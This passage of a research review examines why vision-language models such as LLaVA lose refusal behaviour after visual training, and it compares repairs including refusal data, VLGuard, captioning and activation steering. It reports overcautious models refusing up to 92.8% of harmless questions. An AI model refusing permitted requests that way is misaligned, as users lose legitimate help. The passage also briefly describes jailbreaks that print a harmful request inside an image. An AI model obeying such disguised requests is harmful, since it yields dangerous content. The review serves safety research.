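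They then removed the harmful requests from the training data. They took 2,000 conversations about medical images, replaced one answer in each with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request", and mixed in 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training data. After this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 5.60% of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench. XSTest is a set of text questions that includes harmless ones that sound dangerous. The model still answered 90.4% of its harmless questions, compared with 92.0% before the training.

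Refusals made up 2,000 of the 7,000 new training examples, or 29%. LLaVA then refused about 94% of the harmful requests and very few of the harmless ones, although the new data didn't label which requests were harmful. If it had only learned to refuse more often, it would have refused about 29% of both. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could already distinguish the two, and that visual training had made it tend to comply whenever an image was present. This fits the view that the model recognises harm but doesn't refuse.

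The model may instead have learned to refuse unfamiliar material, because all the refused examples came from medical data and all the answered ones from LLaVA's original training set. MM-SafetyBench's pictures with printed phrases would also be unfamiliar. The model answered 99.9% of harmless questions sampled from its original training set but only 88.4% from MMInstruct, another collection, which is some evidence for this explanation. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain a 94% refusal rate, but harmless questions about pictures with printed phrases would have been a better control. The keyword judge may also make the result look better than it is. The training taught the model to open with a stock refusal but not to stop there, and the judge would miss any harmful material that followed.

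### How much the content of the refusals matters

Wang and colleagues also reran LLaVA's second training stage from Vicuna, with refusals as 2% of the data. This is the most direct test of whether missing refusals caused the problem, because it changes the original training instead of patching the finished model. The effect was much smaller than that of patching. Harmful compliance fell from 96.36% to 58.93% on MM-SafetyBench and stayed above 99% on FigStep, which presents requests as text inside an image. Raising the share of refusals to 5% didn't help.

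Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment, mixing VLGuard into the visual training of Vicuna. The resulting model gave harmful answers to about 8% of requests, averaged over three multimodal benchmarks that include these two. Roughly 2,000 refusals of mostly harmful requests therefore restored refusal more effectively than about 13,000 refusals of harmless ones. Judges and training details differed, but the gap is very large. It suggests that the content of the refusals matters a lot when they are rare, and that Wang and colleagues' stock refusals worked mainly because they made up a large part of a short final round of training.

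### Refusals lost from the backbone

Lee and colleagues mainly studied how visual training affects refusals of plain text. Even with the filtered training data, the average harmful-compliance rate on text-only benchmarks rose from 10.4% to 54.4% for Llama-2-Chat and from 11.6% to 58.7% for Vicuna. Visual training can therefore weaken refusals even without unsafe examples.

This seems to conflict with the finding that LLaVA-1.5 refuses harmful text about as well as the original Vicuna, but the prompts were different. Most of the requests behind these averages came from WildJailbreak, which focuses on jailbreak prompts. On SorryBench, the other text benchmark, the Llama-based model's rate rose only from 6.5% to 26.2%. A model with the altered weights may still be good at refusing plain harmful requests but much worse at refusing disguised ones.

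Changes to the backbone can't directly explain refusal loss as measured here, because the weights are the same with and without an image. They could still make the model's refusals easier to overturn with an image. Lee and colleagues tested part of this idea by freezing layers 6 to 14, which earlier work had linked to refusal, during Vicuna's visual training. This reduced harmful compliance from 58.7% to 47.6% on text, but only from 97.3% to 93.7% on multimodal benchmarks.

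Adding VLGuard to the Llama-based model's visual training cut harmful compliance on multimodal benchmarks from 96.2% to 3.1%, but compliance on text benchmarks fell only from 54.4% to 44.8%. In Tulu 2, another model based on Llama 2, safety training on text alone lowered the text rate by 24 points and the multimodal rate by less than 5. Training on image-and-text examples lowered the text rate to 19.5% and the multimodal rate to 14.0%. The datasets differed in more than their use of images, but the results indicate that a model that learns to refuse text requests doesn't automatically refuse similar requests that include an image. Training examples with images therefore seem to be necessary.

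VLGuard training can make models refuse many harmless questions. When Lee and colleagues applied it after visual training, the Llama-based model refused 73.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 19.6%. This was close to the 68.0% that its backbone, Llama-2-Chat, refused. The Vicuna-based model refused 92.8%, far more than the original Vicuna's 27.3%, so a return to the backbone's behavior can't explain that result.

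Averaging the weights of that overcautious model with those of a model trained for visual conversation lowered the figure to 31.1%, while compliance with harmful requests stayed near 1% on both text and multimodal benchmarks. Accuracy on picture questions was 49.4%, still below the 61.1% of the model without safety training. But the result shows that a single model can refuse most harmful requests with images without refusing nearly everything.

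### Replacing the picture with a caption

On eight areas of MM-SafetyBench, with generated pictures and printed keywords, ECSO, the captioning method from Gou and colleagues, raised the share of harmless replies from LLaVA-1.5-7B from 48.8% to 86.4%. (The paper prints the starting average as 32.1%, but its eight figures average 48.8%, which also matches the stated gain of 37.6 points.)

The text-only questions gave 81.9%, so ECSO again does better than the baseline it is supposed to restore. Gou and colleagues attribute this to their prompt, which asks for a safe answer. Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner test because they only replaced the picture with its caption, and LLaVA still gave few harmful answers on VLSafe.

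The tuned backbone can still refuse these requests when a caption replaces the image. This rules out the simplest version of the weight explanation, in which visual training erased the refusals. It doesn't show why the image tokens matter, because removing them should restore refusals whether they shift the model's activations or the model has learned a habit of answering questions that come with images.

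Using captioning to restore refusal also loses visual detail. Zou and colleagues found that captioning lowered LLaVA's MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 25.4, while ShiftDC left the score at 30.4.

### Whether the explanations compete

An activation shift, a lack of refusals in training and altered weights could all be parts of one process. Visual training rewards helpful answers to questions with images, and it changes the connector and, in LLaVA, the backbone. When the model receives an image, the changed weights produce an activation that makes refusal less likely. If so, evidence for one part doesn't count against the others.

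The repairs support some parts of the explanation better than others. The evidence for an activation shift is strongest for LLaVA with harmful pictures, where JRS-Rem worked and a random direction did not. For blank images, it comes mostly from CMRM, whose success there follows largely from putting the text-only activation back. The evidence for missing refusals is VLGuard's near-zero rates with blank images and the failure of text-only safety training to carry over to pictures. Altered backbone weights are the least supported as a separate cause of refusal loss. MiniGPT-4, whose backbone never changed, appears to lose some refusals with a blank image, and Zou and colleagues lowered its harmful compliance on topical pictures from 48.0% to 40.5% with ShiftDC alone. But its loss with a blank image was only 6 points, so changes to the backbone may make the effect larger.

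Researchers could separate these causes by testing LLaVA after each of its two training stages. After the first stage, the connector is trained but Vicuna is unchanged. If a blank image already weakens refusal then, the image tokens are enough to cause the loss. If refusal weakens only after the second stage, the changes to Vicuna are needed too. Researchers could then run the second stage with and without VLGuard and measure how far an image shifts the activations in each model. A smaller shift along the refused–answered direction in the VLGuard model would mean that the added refusals work by correcting the activations. If that model refused despite an equally large shift, the shift alone could not explain the loss of refusal.
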